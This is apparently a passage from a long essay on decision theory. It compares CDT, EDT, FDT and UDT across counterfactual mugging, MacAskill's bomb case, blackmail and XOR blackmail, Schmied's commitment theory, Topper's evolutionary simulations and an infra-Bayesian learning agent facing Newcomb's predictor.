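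Nesov's commenters offered ways to make paying seem natural. One was to imagine that the coin had come up heads and the predictor had said, "I'm sorry, I would have given you $10,000, but I saw that you would have refused to pay." Anyone hearing that would wish to be a person who pays. Another commenter objected that the coin had in fact come up tails, so paying now could not improve anyone's chance of the $10,000.

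In another comparison, your neighbour Bob buys you one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize while you are out, spending $100 of his own money. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Several commenters would pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they would also be repaying a friend and encouraging him to do such favours again, whereas the predictor is never coming back.

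Refusing to pay looks worse in a symmetrical version of the problem. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who never pays gets nothing. But this does not show that a person should care about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. If Eve expects to reason the same way after heads and after tails, paying is good evidence that she would have paid in the other case too, so she pays for the $10,000 she will actually receive. In the original problem, only someone who gives weight to the heads case after seeing tails has a reason to pay.

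### Which earlier standpoint?

The policy is worth $4,950 when judged before the toss, but −$100 when judged after the coin lands tails. If x is the probability of heads at the time of judging, paying is worth $10,000x − $100(1 − x). This is positive whenever x is above about 0.0099, so someone who was 99% sure of tails should still pay, but someone who was 99.5% sure should refuse. A follower of UDT therefore has to say which earlier opinion counts.

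Meacham considers three ways to define a person's initial credences in his own theory. They might be the first credences she ever had, but it seems arbitrary to defer to the opinions of an infant. They might instead be the credences she *ought* to have if she had no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers either of these to the first. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one reasonable set of credences to hold without evidence. If there are several, two people with the same present beliefs might rightly give different answers to Nesov's predictor.

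This matters because other predictors are possible. One of Nesov's commenters imagined a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let p be the probability, judged in advance, of meeting this opposite predictor instead of Nesov's. Being someone who pays is then worth $4,950(1 − p) on average, and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. If the two predictors seemed equally likely, paying would be worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

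A follower of UDT judges the policy by the probabilities she had before any predictor turned up, so she cannot dismiss the opposite predictor just because Nesov's is the one that appeared. Another commenter replied that it is just as easy to imagine a third predictor who reverses the rewards of the second, so that the two cancel out. But they cancel only if they are about equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse the $100 only if he knew about the opposite predictor, so he would miss the $10,000 if it asked what he would have done without that knowledge.

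Meacham also considers the complaint that a person should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not by those she started with. He thinks this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility now. In his view, one defends a decision rule by showing that its advice is intuitively correct. By that standard, the coin toss does not help his theory much, since under the theory people should give $100 to a stranger for nothing. He admits that cohesive decision theory also has an awkward consequence for an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening in a bar without drinking but expects to give in to temptation. According to the theory, she should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The theory judges strategies as if she were certain to follow them, so its advice can be bad for someone who might not.

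### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Nesov added a postscript in which the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of many-worlds quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. If the coin were quantum, a person who accepted the interpretation might pay for the sake of versions of herself who saw heads and received $10,000, but almost no such versions exist when the coin is deterministic. The policy of paying is still worth $4,950 by the probabilities she assigned before the toss, because she did not know then how the coin would land.

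We can also replace the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose the predictor chooses the millionth decimal digit without knowing what it is, and treats even as heads and odd as tails. Someone who has never calculated or looked up the digit should regard even and odd as about equally likely. The predictor then calculates the digit, announces that it is odd, and asks for $100.

A deterministic coin could have landed heads if the past had been slightly different, but the digit could not have been even under any circumstances. The person who pays therefore gives up money for the sake of a reward she could never have received.

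We might still think that she should pay. If two people who do not know the digit bet on it, the loser cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the result was mathematically necessary. But the loser agreed to the terms beforehand, while the person who meets the predictor was never consulted.

For a follower of UDT, the answer depends on how much mathematics the earlier standpoint includes. If it includes every mathematical truth, the probability that the digit is even is zero, paying is worth −$100, and she should refuse. If it includes only what she could work out in her head, paying is worth $4,950. A computer program that calculates a million digits of pi at startup might never have had a standpoint from which the digit was uncertain. It could judge its policies from an imaginary standpoint with less mathematics, but it is not clear how much to remove. A standpoint with no arithmetic would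 be useless, since nobody could calculate from it that 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 is $4,950.

A program that keeps calculating also improves the probabilities it gives to unproved statements, so UDT needs a rule for which probabilities to use when judging a policy. If it uses the latest ones, it refuses to pay when the outcome depends on a digit of pi but still pays when it depends on a coin toss, even though both seemed equally uncertain before the predictor spoke. If it uses earlier ones, it may ignore a proof it has already found and pay for the sake of a case it knows to be impossible.

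## The bomb and the blackmailer

A person who pays after the coin lands tails loses $100 by following the best policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which a person dies by following the best policy.

### The bomb

A woman faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. It was wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. It left a note explaining that it had predicted she would take Right and had therefore put a bomb in Left. The woman is happy. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

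Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, would pay the $100. According to MacAskill, Fiona, who follows FDT, would take Left and burn. She would reason that if her decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100.

Whether FDT gives this advice depends on what the simulated woman saw, which MacAskill does not specify. Suppose she saw no note. Fiona can then take Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns her of a bomb. The predictor will almost always foresee "Left" and leave the box empty. If it makes a mistake, she reads the note, takes Right and pays $100. This policy is better than always taking Left, because she would burn to death if she took Left after such a mistake.

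Suppose instead that the simulated woman did see a note. The predictor then had to decide what the note would say before knowing what she would do. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an online defence of the theory, points out that someone could do the opposite of whatever the note predicted. No predictor could reliably predict such a person's choice. Gibbard and Harper's version of the transparent boxes has a similar problem.

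In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied removes the ambiguity with a version he calls Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, and there is no note. The predictor forecasts what the woman would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*, though Schmied does not say how it makes the forecast. He also replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, but keeping the fee makes the calculation easier. Let D be the dollar loss she would consider as bad as burning to death.

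| Policy on seeing a bomb | Forecast is correct | Forecast is incorrect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, and she loses nothing | Bomb, and she burns to death | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Bomb, and she pays $100 | No bomb, and she loses nothing | Just under $100 |

Before the predictor acts, taking Left is the better policy if D × 10⁻²⁴ is less than $100. This holds if D is less than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. People who drive across town to save $20 accept a far greater risk of a terrible death than one in a trillion trillion.

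Someone who would not accept any risk of burning to save any amount of money would take Right even if she followed FDT. But this doesn't help FDT much, because the same problem would arise with a less terrible outcome than burning.

The bomb case also differs from the transparent boxes, where someone who would leave the $1,000 behind nearly always sees the million and takes it home. Someone who would take Left nearly always sees no bomb. If she does see one, the predictor has already made a mistake it makes once in a trillion trillion predictions, and following her policy will kill her and gain her nothing.

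### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses the bomb to argue for a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a person is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She has no uncertainty to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to decide. The woman knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100. Fiona violates the principle by taking Left.

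One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the physical world. MacAskill answers that people may be certain of whatever they count as their evidence. He adds that a similar principle for people who are nearly certain would serve his purpose just as well.

A real person in this position would have good reason to doubt the story. If Fiona knows that she takes Left whenever she sees a bomb, she is far more likely to be hallucinating, or to have misunderstood the rules, than to be seeing the predictor's one mistake. Schmied agrees that anyone who really faced this situation should wonder whether she had gone mad, but he stipulates that the woman's beliefs are correct.

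Such doubts can also change which policy is best. Suppose there is a small chance u that the bomb will be in Left whatever she would do. Taking Left then has an expected loss of about u × D, where D is the dollar loss she considers as bad as burning to death, while taking Right still costs about $100. If D is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if u is below 1 in 100,000. A follower of FDT who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 would take Right and pay the $100. FDT therefore recommends burning only to someone who is extremely confident in the predictor. That makes the case less alarming in practice, but MacAskill can still ask whether the advice would be right if she were that confident.

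Fiona violates Guaranteed Payoffs by leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, and a selfish hitchhiker violates it by paying the driver. Someone who approves of both choices has rejected the principle before hearing about the bomb. Appealing to the principle alone won't persuade them, but the bomb case may make them reconsider how much they are willing to give up for a good policy.

### Why take Left?

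Followers of FDT point out that someone who would take Left almost never faces the bomb. If a trillion trillion such people met the predictor, about one would burn and each of the others would save $100, while nearly everyone who would take Right would have to pay it. FDT's followers conclude that we should judge a policy by what it was expected to achieve before the predictor acted. A bet at a trillion trillion to one in a gambler's favour is a good bet even if she loses and regrets it.

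But unlike the gambler, who can do nothing once the dice have landed, the woman can still take Right and live. Fiona would answer that if the woman were going to change her mind at this point, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, and she would never have had such good odds. Carl can accept all of this and deny only that it gives someone already looking at the bomb a reason to burn.

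An early commenter on Schwarz's post went further and argued that such situations may be impossible. If a blackmailer never makes a mistake about who will refuse to pay, anyone who receives a threat can be certain that they will pay. The commenter thought it pointless to ask how a follower of FDT would fare in a situation that no follower of FDT could be in. Schwarz replied that he meant the predictors in his examples to be fallible. The same reply works for the bomb, since MacAskill's predictor occasionally makes mistakes. The situation is extremely unlikely but possible, so FDT has to recommend an action in it.

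The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog takes the same view in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). For him, it does not matter how rare the case is, because the woman has no uncertainty left and knows that taking Left will not benefit her at all. He also offers a case that is not rare for followers of FDT. Everybody in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes a man only if it foresees that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth W to him and keeping his leg is worth L, the two policies are worth

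Cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Keeping the leg: 0.001 × W

Cutting off the leg is the better policy whenever W is even slightly more than L, so Fiona cuts it off. She can't say that she is almost never in this position, since nearly everyone with her policy wakes up and has to follow it. But unlike the woman who burns, she has had thirty years of life that she would otherwise almost certainly have missed. The case is like the hitchhiker's, except that Fiona loses a leg instead of $1,000 and has no promise to keep. Anyone who thinks that a selfish hitchhiker should pay has to either explain why the size of the loss matters or accept that the man should cut off his leg.

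### Perhaps she is only a forecast

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that Fiona knows she will burn. In MacAskill's original story, the predictor simulates her. According to the post, the simulated Fiona sees whatever the real one sees, so neither can tell which she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left kills nobody and causes the predictor to leave the real box empty.

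The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms. A coin toss decided which room, but she can't tell how it landed. She may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take it, because it is worth $4,950 on average. She couldn't follow advice to leave the box if the coin had landed tails.

However, the woman with the bomb can't assume that she is equally likely to be real or simulated, because the odds depend on what she would choose. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, in which there is a bomb in Left. Someone who would take Right can expect to see a bomb whether she is real or simulated, so the two are about equally likely. Taking Left would then give her a one-half chance of saving the real woman $100 and a one-half chance of burning to death, so she should take Right. Someone who would take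 Left sees a bomb whenever she is the simulation, but only once in a trillion trillion times when she is real. She can be almost certain that she is the simulation, so taking Left seems safe to her. The argument therefore reassures people who would already take Left, but gives nobody else a reason to take it.

Bentham's Bulldog has two further objections. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the woman knows she is not the simulation. The second is that if she were the simulation and cared only about herself, she would not mind whether the real woman had to pay $100. A defender of FDT could answer the second objection by supposing that she cares about the real woman, as Neal supposes of Carl.

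A commenter on the same defence of FDT suggests a simpler test, in which the predictor carefully analyses the woman's brain instead of simulating her. Fiona's calculation stays the same, so she still takes Left, although she now has no particular reason to think she might be a simulation. Schmied's version doesn't mention a simulation either. So the possibility of being a simulation may make the advice easier to accept in some versions of the story, but FDT doesn't rely on it.

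One of Schwarz's readers quoted a similar argument about blackmail from a LessWrong user, who had written that a victim who refuses to pay is probably just a hypothetical version of himself in a very improbable world. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

### Ordinary blackmail

Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The man is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. According to FDT, he should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably not have threatened someone who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, and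 that avoiding the threat "isn't on the table."

How small a demand Fiona would refuse depends on how the blackmailer makes mistakes. Another of Schwarz's readers pointed out that some blackmailers might threaten people without first predicting what they will do, and that FDT would then recommend paying if the demand was small enough. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Let u be the chance that he also threatens someone who would refuse. The expected losses are:

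Someone who would pay: the amount demanded

Someone who would refuse: u × $100,000

If the demand is $1, refusing is the better policy only if u is below 1 in 100,000, but if the demand is $99,000, u need only be below 99%. So FDT does not recommend defying every blackmailer. Schwarz accepted the reader's point but answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend accepting ruin rather than paying $1. He is right, since u could be one in a million, and refusing would then be the better policy even at $1.

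Schwarz describes another way to discourage blackmail, in which pride replaces Fiona's policy of refusing. In his longer version of the story, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's secret, but revealing it would also expose her as a blackmailer, so she gains nothing from threatening someone who will refuse. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring them both down than give in, refusing is the right choice under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him.

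Pride differs from Fiona's reasoning, however. A sufficiently proud man would refuse to pay even a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting anything. Fiona would pay that blackmailer $1, because refusing would not have made the threat any less likely. Pride also changes what Donald wants, whereas Fiona wants only to avoid ruin and keep her money.

Schwarz built on another reader's comment to describe a case with a favour instead of a threat. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She cannot make him return it, but she convinces him that on Monday she had just read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out that under FDT he should return the $9. This amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Carl would keep all $20, but if Fred follows FDT, he gives her the $9, because $11 is better than $10.

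Schwarz calls FDT's advice in such cases insane, but concedes that this is not much of an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying the blackmailer would be irrational, and Schwarz doubts that either side could prove its case from neutral premises. Bentham's Bulldog, like Parfit, separates useful dispositions from rational acts. He accepts that it is *better to be* the kind of person who refuses, but denies that this makes refusing rational once the threat has arrived.

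### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a stranger kind of blackmail, called XOR blackmail, in which an agent who follows EDT pays and one who follows CDT refuses. The problem comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. "XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sent the letter only because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay.

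| | House has no termites | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives, and she loses $1,000 | No letter, and she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse on receiving the letter | No letter, and she loses nothing | Letter arrives, and she loses $1,000,000 |

Eve receives the letter and pays. If the letter is true, paying would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, although it does nothing to protect her house. A predictor who knows how Eve reasons can therefore get money from her by sending letters that are good news only because she will pay.

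The tickle defence, which allowed Susan to smoke, does not help Eve. She pays even if she knows everything about her own beliefs and desires, because refusing would still be evidence of termites even if she were almost certain that she will pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her is to make her assign zero probability to paying, so that she cannot calculate an expected payoff for it. They object that a decision theory should not need someone to work out the right answer first and convince the agent that she will choose it.

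Carl refuses because paying does not affect whether there are termites. If p is his probability that the house has them, he expects to lose $1,000,000p if he refuses and $1,000,000p + $1,000 if he pays. The same reasoning leads him to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Fiona also refuses, but she reasons about when the letter would arrive. Let r be the probability of termites before she receives anything. The expected losses are:

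Policy of paying: $1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − r)

Policy of refusing: $1,000,000r

If r is 10%, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for refusing. Fiona's policy determines whether she gets the letter when her house is sound (if she would pay) or when it has termites (if she would refuse), but it doesn't change the chance of termites. So if she receives the letter and refuses, she can be confident that she has termites. She still has no reason to pay, because with a policy of paying she would have had the same termites and not received the letter.

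Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Eve could therefore ask Carl and Fiona why they aren't rich, just as one-boxers ask two-boxers. Carl can give his usual answer, that refusing to pay did not cause the larger loss. Fiona can answer that among everyone who has heard such a rumour, whether or not they receive a letter, those who would refuse lose less on average.

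This case gives a follower of CDT no reason to switch to FDT, since she would refuse under either theory. It also doesn't show that every evidential theory requires paying. If r were 10%, Eve would spend up to $900 to bind herself to refuse before the predictor has done anything and before any letter arrives. Under a version of EDT that chose policies by her earlier probabilities, she would refuse without any binding. The problem comes from treating correlations as reasons *after* learning that the letter has arrived.

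### A theory of commitment

MacAskill finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares are evaluating acts, people or decision procedures. He illustrates the difference with chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, one might hold that Right is the rational act in front of the bomb even though the most useful disposition is to take Left.

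Schmied starts from this possible compromise. He proposes calling FDT and related views "commitment theory" and no longer presenting them as rivals to CDT and EDT. In his first example, a blackmailer demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat leaves the blackmailer slightly worse off, so he makes it only if he predicts that the victim will pay. Everyone agrees that if the victim can bind himself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his prediction, he should. Since people can't foresee every such situation, Schmied suggests that they commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. He calls this the "great commitment".

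A person who has made the great commitment pays the driver after reaching the city and takes Left despite the bomb. Schmied imagines her weeping, reaching for Right and finding that she cannot betray her past self. She need not believe that burning is rational or that she can affect the past. She can use decision theory to work out which choices are rational, and commitment theory to work out how to make her future self act irrationally when that is useful. Followers of FDT could keep their practical advice, and much of their technical work would become research into what the great commitment covers.

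This resembles Parfit's rational irrationality, but it requires one general commitment instead of a new disposition for each kind of problem. In his notes to the post, Schmied argues that this is an advantage over evaluating acts, rules and dispositions separately, because a person may meet a situation that none of her existing dispositions covers. He considers Meacham's cohesive decision theory the academic theory closest to FDT, but objects that anyone who accepts Meacham's theory must still call it rational to burn.

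Schmied thinks it is a tautology that people should make the great commitment. It may be a tautology that a good commitment would be good to have, but it does not follow that making one has good effects. Carl's commitment would be worth making if it influenced predictors who had not yet examined him. But the predictor in the bomb story is long dead. If that predictor had already made its forecast, the commitment could not cause it to leave out the bomb, and would only oblige Carl to burn if he saw a bomb. CDT would tell him to exclude such cases from his commitment.

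Schmied answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough to distinguish someone who will make the great commitment from someone who already follows FDT. That seems true, but it means that whether the two theories agree depends on which predictors people happen to meet.

People might also be unable to keep such a commitment. Schmied thinks they can to some extent, since someone who resolves at night to get up early may do so even if she no longer feels like it in the morning. But he accepts that nobody knows whether a resolution could hold when keeping it meant burning to death. If someone sincerely made the commitment but would break it on seeing the bomb, a good predictor would foresee this, and she would have to pay the $100. She would lose little by failing, and a follower of CDT might reasonably be relieved.

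The proposal would also require followers of FDT to give up their claim about what is rational. Wei Dai, whose 2009 post led to UDT, objected to this in the comments. He considers the meaning of "rational" more important than making FDT's advice easier to accept. He doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational until a more elegant theory, on which people should always do what is rational, has been ruled out. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that such a compromise would win converts in the short run but cause more confusion later. Schmied doesn't think the compromise ultimately works, and offers it mainly to help the two camps understand each other.

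Even if they accepted it, they would still have to settle what depends on a commitment. Under the great commitment, a person acts as she would have bound herself to act, but she can't work out what that is without knowing how other agents would have responded. Schmied acknowledges that this is a separate question, on which CDT, EDT and FDT still differ. It matters most when the other agent is similar to her but has never examined her. If Carl commits to cooperating with a stranger in another galaxy, his commitment doesn't affect what the stranger does. He would have a reason to make it only if he already thought that a choice could matter other than through its effects.

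## Populations and learning agents that face predictors

Followers of FDT sometimes accept a loss because people with their policy do better overall. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on the claim that such people get more of what they want. One-boxers had long made a simpler version of this argument, asking why two-boxers, if they are so clever, leave with a thousand dollars while one-boxers leave with a million.

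### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. If a good predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, irrational people will get rich, and their wealth is no evidence of good judgement.

Lewis then concluded that one-boxers did not have to accept this reply. He found that a predictor cannot openly reward whichever choice is irrational according to EDT, because once the predictor announces a million for a choice, that choice is good news and EDT recommends it. A follower of EDT can therefore never expect irrationality, as she understands it, to pay, and she can consistently keep treating the one-boxers' wealth as evidence that they chose well. Lewis called this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument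 leaves the debate unresolved.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells tries to settle the dispute by imagining an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed woman who takes one box every month soon has far more money than a green-eyed woman who takes both. But the blue-eyed woman gives up $1,000 each month, and she is rich only because she has better opportunities. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they are rich because they tend to have the neural property that the scan detects.

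Fiona, who follows FDT, can agree about the blue eyes. Her eye colour doesn't depend on her decision procedure, so she would take both boxes in that case, but she would take one box if the scan detected how she makes decisions. She and Wells disagree about what an equal opportunity is. For Wells, two people have equal opportunities only if the things outside their control, including what is in the box, are equally favourable when they choose. Fiona thinks it is enough that the predictor applies the same rule to everyone and responds to what they would choose.

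Wells also describes a problem in which everyone has the same chances even by his standard. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A person can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which brings no extra benefit. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy it and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she will take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and she will buy it. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

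Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If Eve, who follows EDT, sees the light on, buying the box would mean it holds the cheque, since otherwise the light would be off, so she would gain $3,000. Taking it for free would be worth about $2,667, because there would be a one-third chance that it holds the bill. If the light is off, buying the box is worth −$3,667 and taking it for free is worth −$4,000. So she buys the box either way and loses $2,000 on average. Because she can foresee this, she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000.

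Carl, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Fiona does the same, because her procedure can affect the light but not the coin that filled the box. This version of "why ain'cha rich?" is therefore a good argument against EDT, but it does not help in choosing between CDT and FDT.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is always possible to invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends the option that comes first in the alphabet. It usually gives terrible advice, but its followers would prosper if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A two-boxer might say that Newcomb's predictor similarly favours followers of EDT and FDT.

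Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone can get the million from Newcomb's predictor by predictably taking one box, whatever their reasons. They add that we already know alphabetical decision theory gives bad advice in other problems. Without similar evidence against FDT, saying that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes what the two-boxer is trying to prove.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem would be unfair if it paid agents for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

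Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition of a fair problem needs work. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl might win, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead compare Fiona's result with Carl's result against a copy of himself. But they have no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

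Schwarz objects that the word "depends" already favours FDT. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser cannot control. Schwarz's objection seems right, because we cannot decide whether Newcomb's problem is fair without first deciding whether a forecast depends on the choice in the way that matters, and the theories disagree about that.

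### Three games in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tries to settle the matter with computer simulations. Agents of different types play a game many times, and the types that earn more tend to spread. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also changes a further 0.1% to a random type, which Topper calls mutation.

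One game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 4 |

Topper's 10,000 agents are divided equally among Cooperators, who always cooperate; Defectors, who always defect; and FDT agents. The Defectors represent followers of CDT, who defect in a single game because defecting earns three more points whatever the opponent does. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if it receives the signal for another FDT agent, and otherwise defects. In the first generation, FDT agents earn an expected 6.8 points a game, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. FDT agents go on to take over the population.

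They need a reasonably accurate signal. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over. A calculation shows why the change comes there. Suppose that the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. If a 65% accurate signal says "FDT", the opponent is an FDT agent with probability 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.175), or about 0.79. Cooperating with a Defector costs three points. Against an FDT agent, it gains three points if the opponent has also seen "FDT" and loses three otherwise, an average gain of 0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.9. Overall, cooperating gains

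0.79 × 0.9 − 0.21 × 3 ≈ 0.1 points

With a 60% accurate signal, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.3 points.

FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs, and they took over a population that began with about nine Defectors for every FDT agent. But when Topper switched off mutation, that ratio stayed about the same. With mutation, according to Topper, the FDT agents behaved like Defectors until they were about as common as the Defectors, and then began cooperating. Up to that point, they had become more common through random changes of type, not higher earnings.

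The model also assumes that nobody can fake a signal. A Defector who looked like an FDT agent would get ten points from many of the opponents who now defect against it. And with a 90% accurate signal, a type that cooperated with anyone who seemed to be its own kind would do as well as FDT without using any decision theory. Unlike that type, Topper's FDT agents notice when cooperation no longer benefits them. They are still rather crude, since they defect on seeing the wrong signal even when they know that everyone in the population is an FDT agent.

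Topper's next game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with 3,000 agents divided equally between CDT and FDT. The larger prize is 10,000, the smaller is 1,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. FDT agents take one box if they see both full, and earn 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 on average. CDT agents always take both and earn 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents soon take over, even if none exist at the start and the first appear by mutation.

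If H is the larger prize, L the smaller and R the predictor's accuracy, taking one box is the better policy when

(2R − 1) × H > R × L

At an accuracy of 0.689, for instance, the larger prize must be at least 1.8 times the smaller. Topper ran the game six times with random prizes and accuracies, and FDT agents dominated in three. When one-boxing is not worthwhile, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents.

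A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The program pays 9,910 to one type and 1,100 to the other and copies high earners, so the richer type is bound to spread. The simulation shows which type would do better in a world with such predictors, and nobody disputed that. Topper argues that our own world is somewhat like this, because people can often tell whether someone is trustworthy and treat her better if she is. That is a reason to care about the result, but Wells could still say that the predictor gives the two types unequal opportunities.

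In the last game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Topper includes CDT agents, FDT agents and agents who guess at random. An FDT agent assumes that all the other FDT agents will make the same guess as it does. Topper's CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents and estimate the average from everybody else. With equal numbers of each type, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Some CDT agents remain because once the random guessers have gone, both types guess zero and do equally well.

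Topper concedes that these CDT agents are rather shallow. A CDT agent doesn't treat her guess as affecting other people's, but she can still have accurate beliefs about what they will guess. If all the CDT agents had such beliefs, CDT and FDT agents would both guess 20 in the first round. The average would be 30, and everyone except the random guessers would be exactly right. FDT's advantage in this game therefore comes from how Topper programmed the CDT agents.

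### A learning agent and Newcomb's predictor

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test a different kind of agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out acts and uses the rewards to improve its choices. An infra-Bayesian agent can also allow for possibilities that it has no good way to assign probabilities to. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these cases.

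In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability c of taking one box. The predictor reads the policy, not the final act, and forecasts one-boxing with probability c(2R − 1) + 1 − R, where R is its accuracy. A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The expected reward is

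10 × [c(2R − 1) + 1 − R] + (1 − c) = 11 − 10R + c(20R − 11)

This rises with c when R is above 0.55 and falls when R is below 0.55, so the agent should always take one box in the first case and always take both in the second. The agent's choices, averaged over 1,000 rounds, matched the best policy at each accuracy tested.

But the agent did not discover this from experience. Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to find the policy with the highest value. They say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Their agents do learn in another experiment, which has no predictor. In that experiment they choose between two gambling machines, and the better one may carry a small risk of a huge loss.

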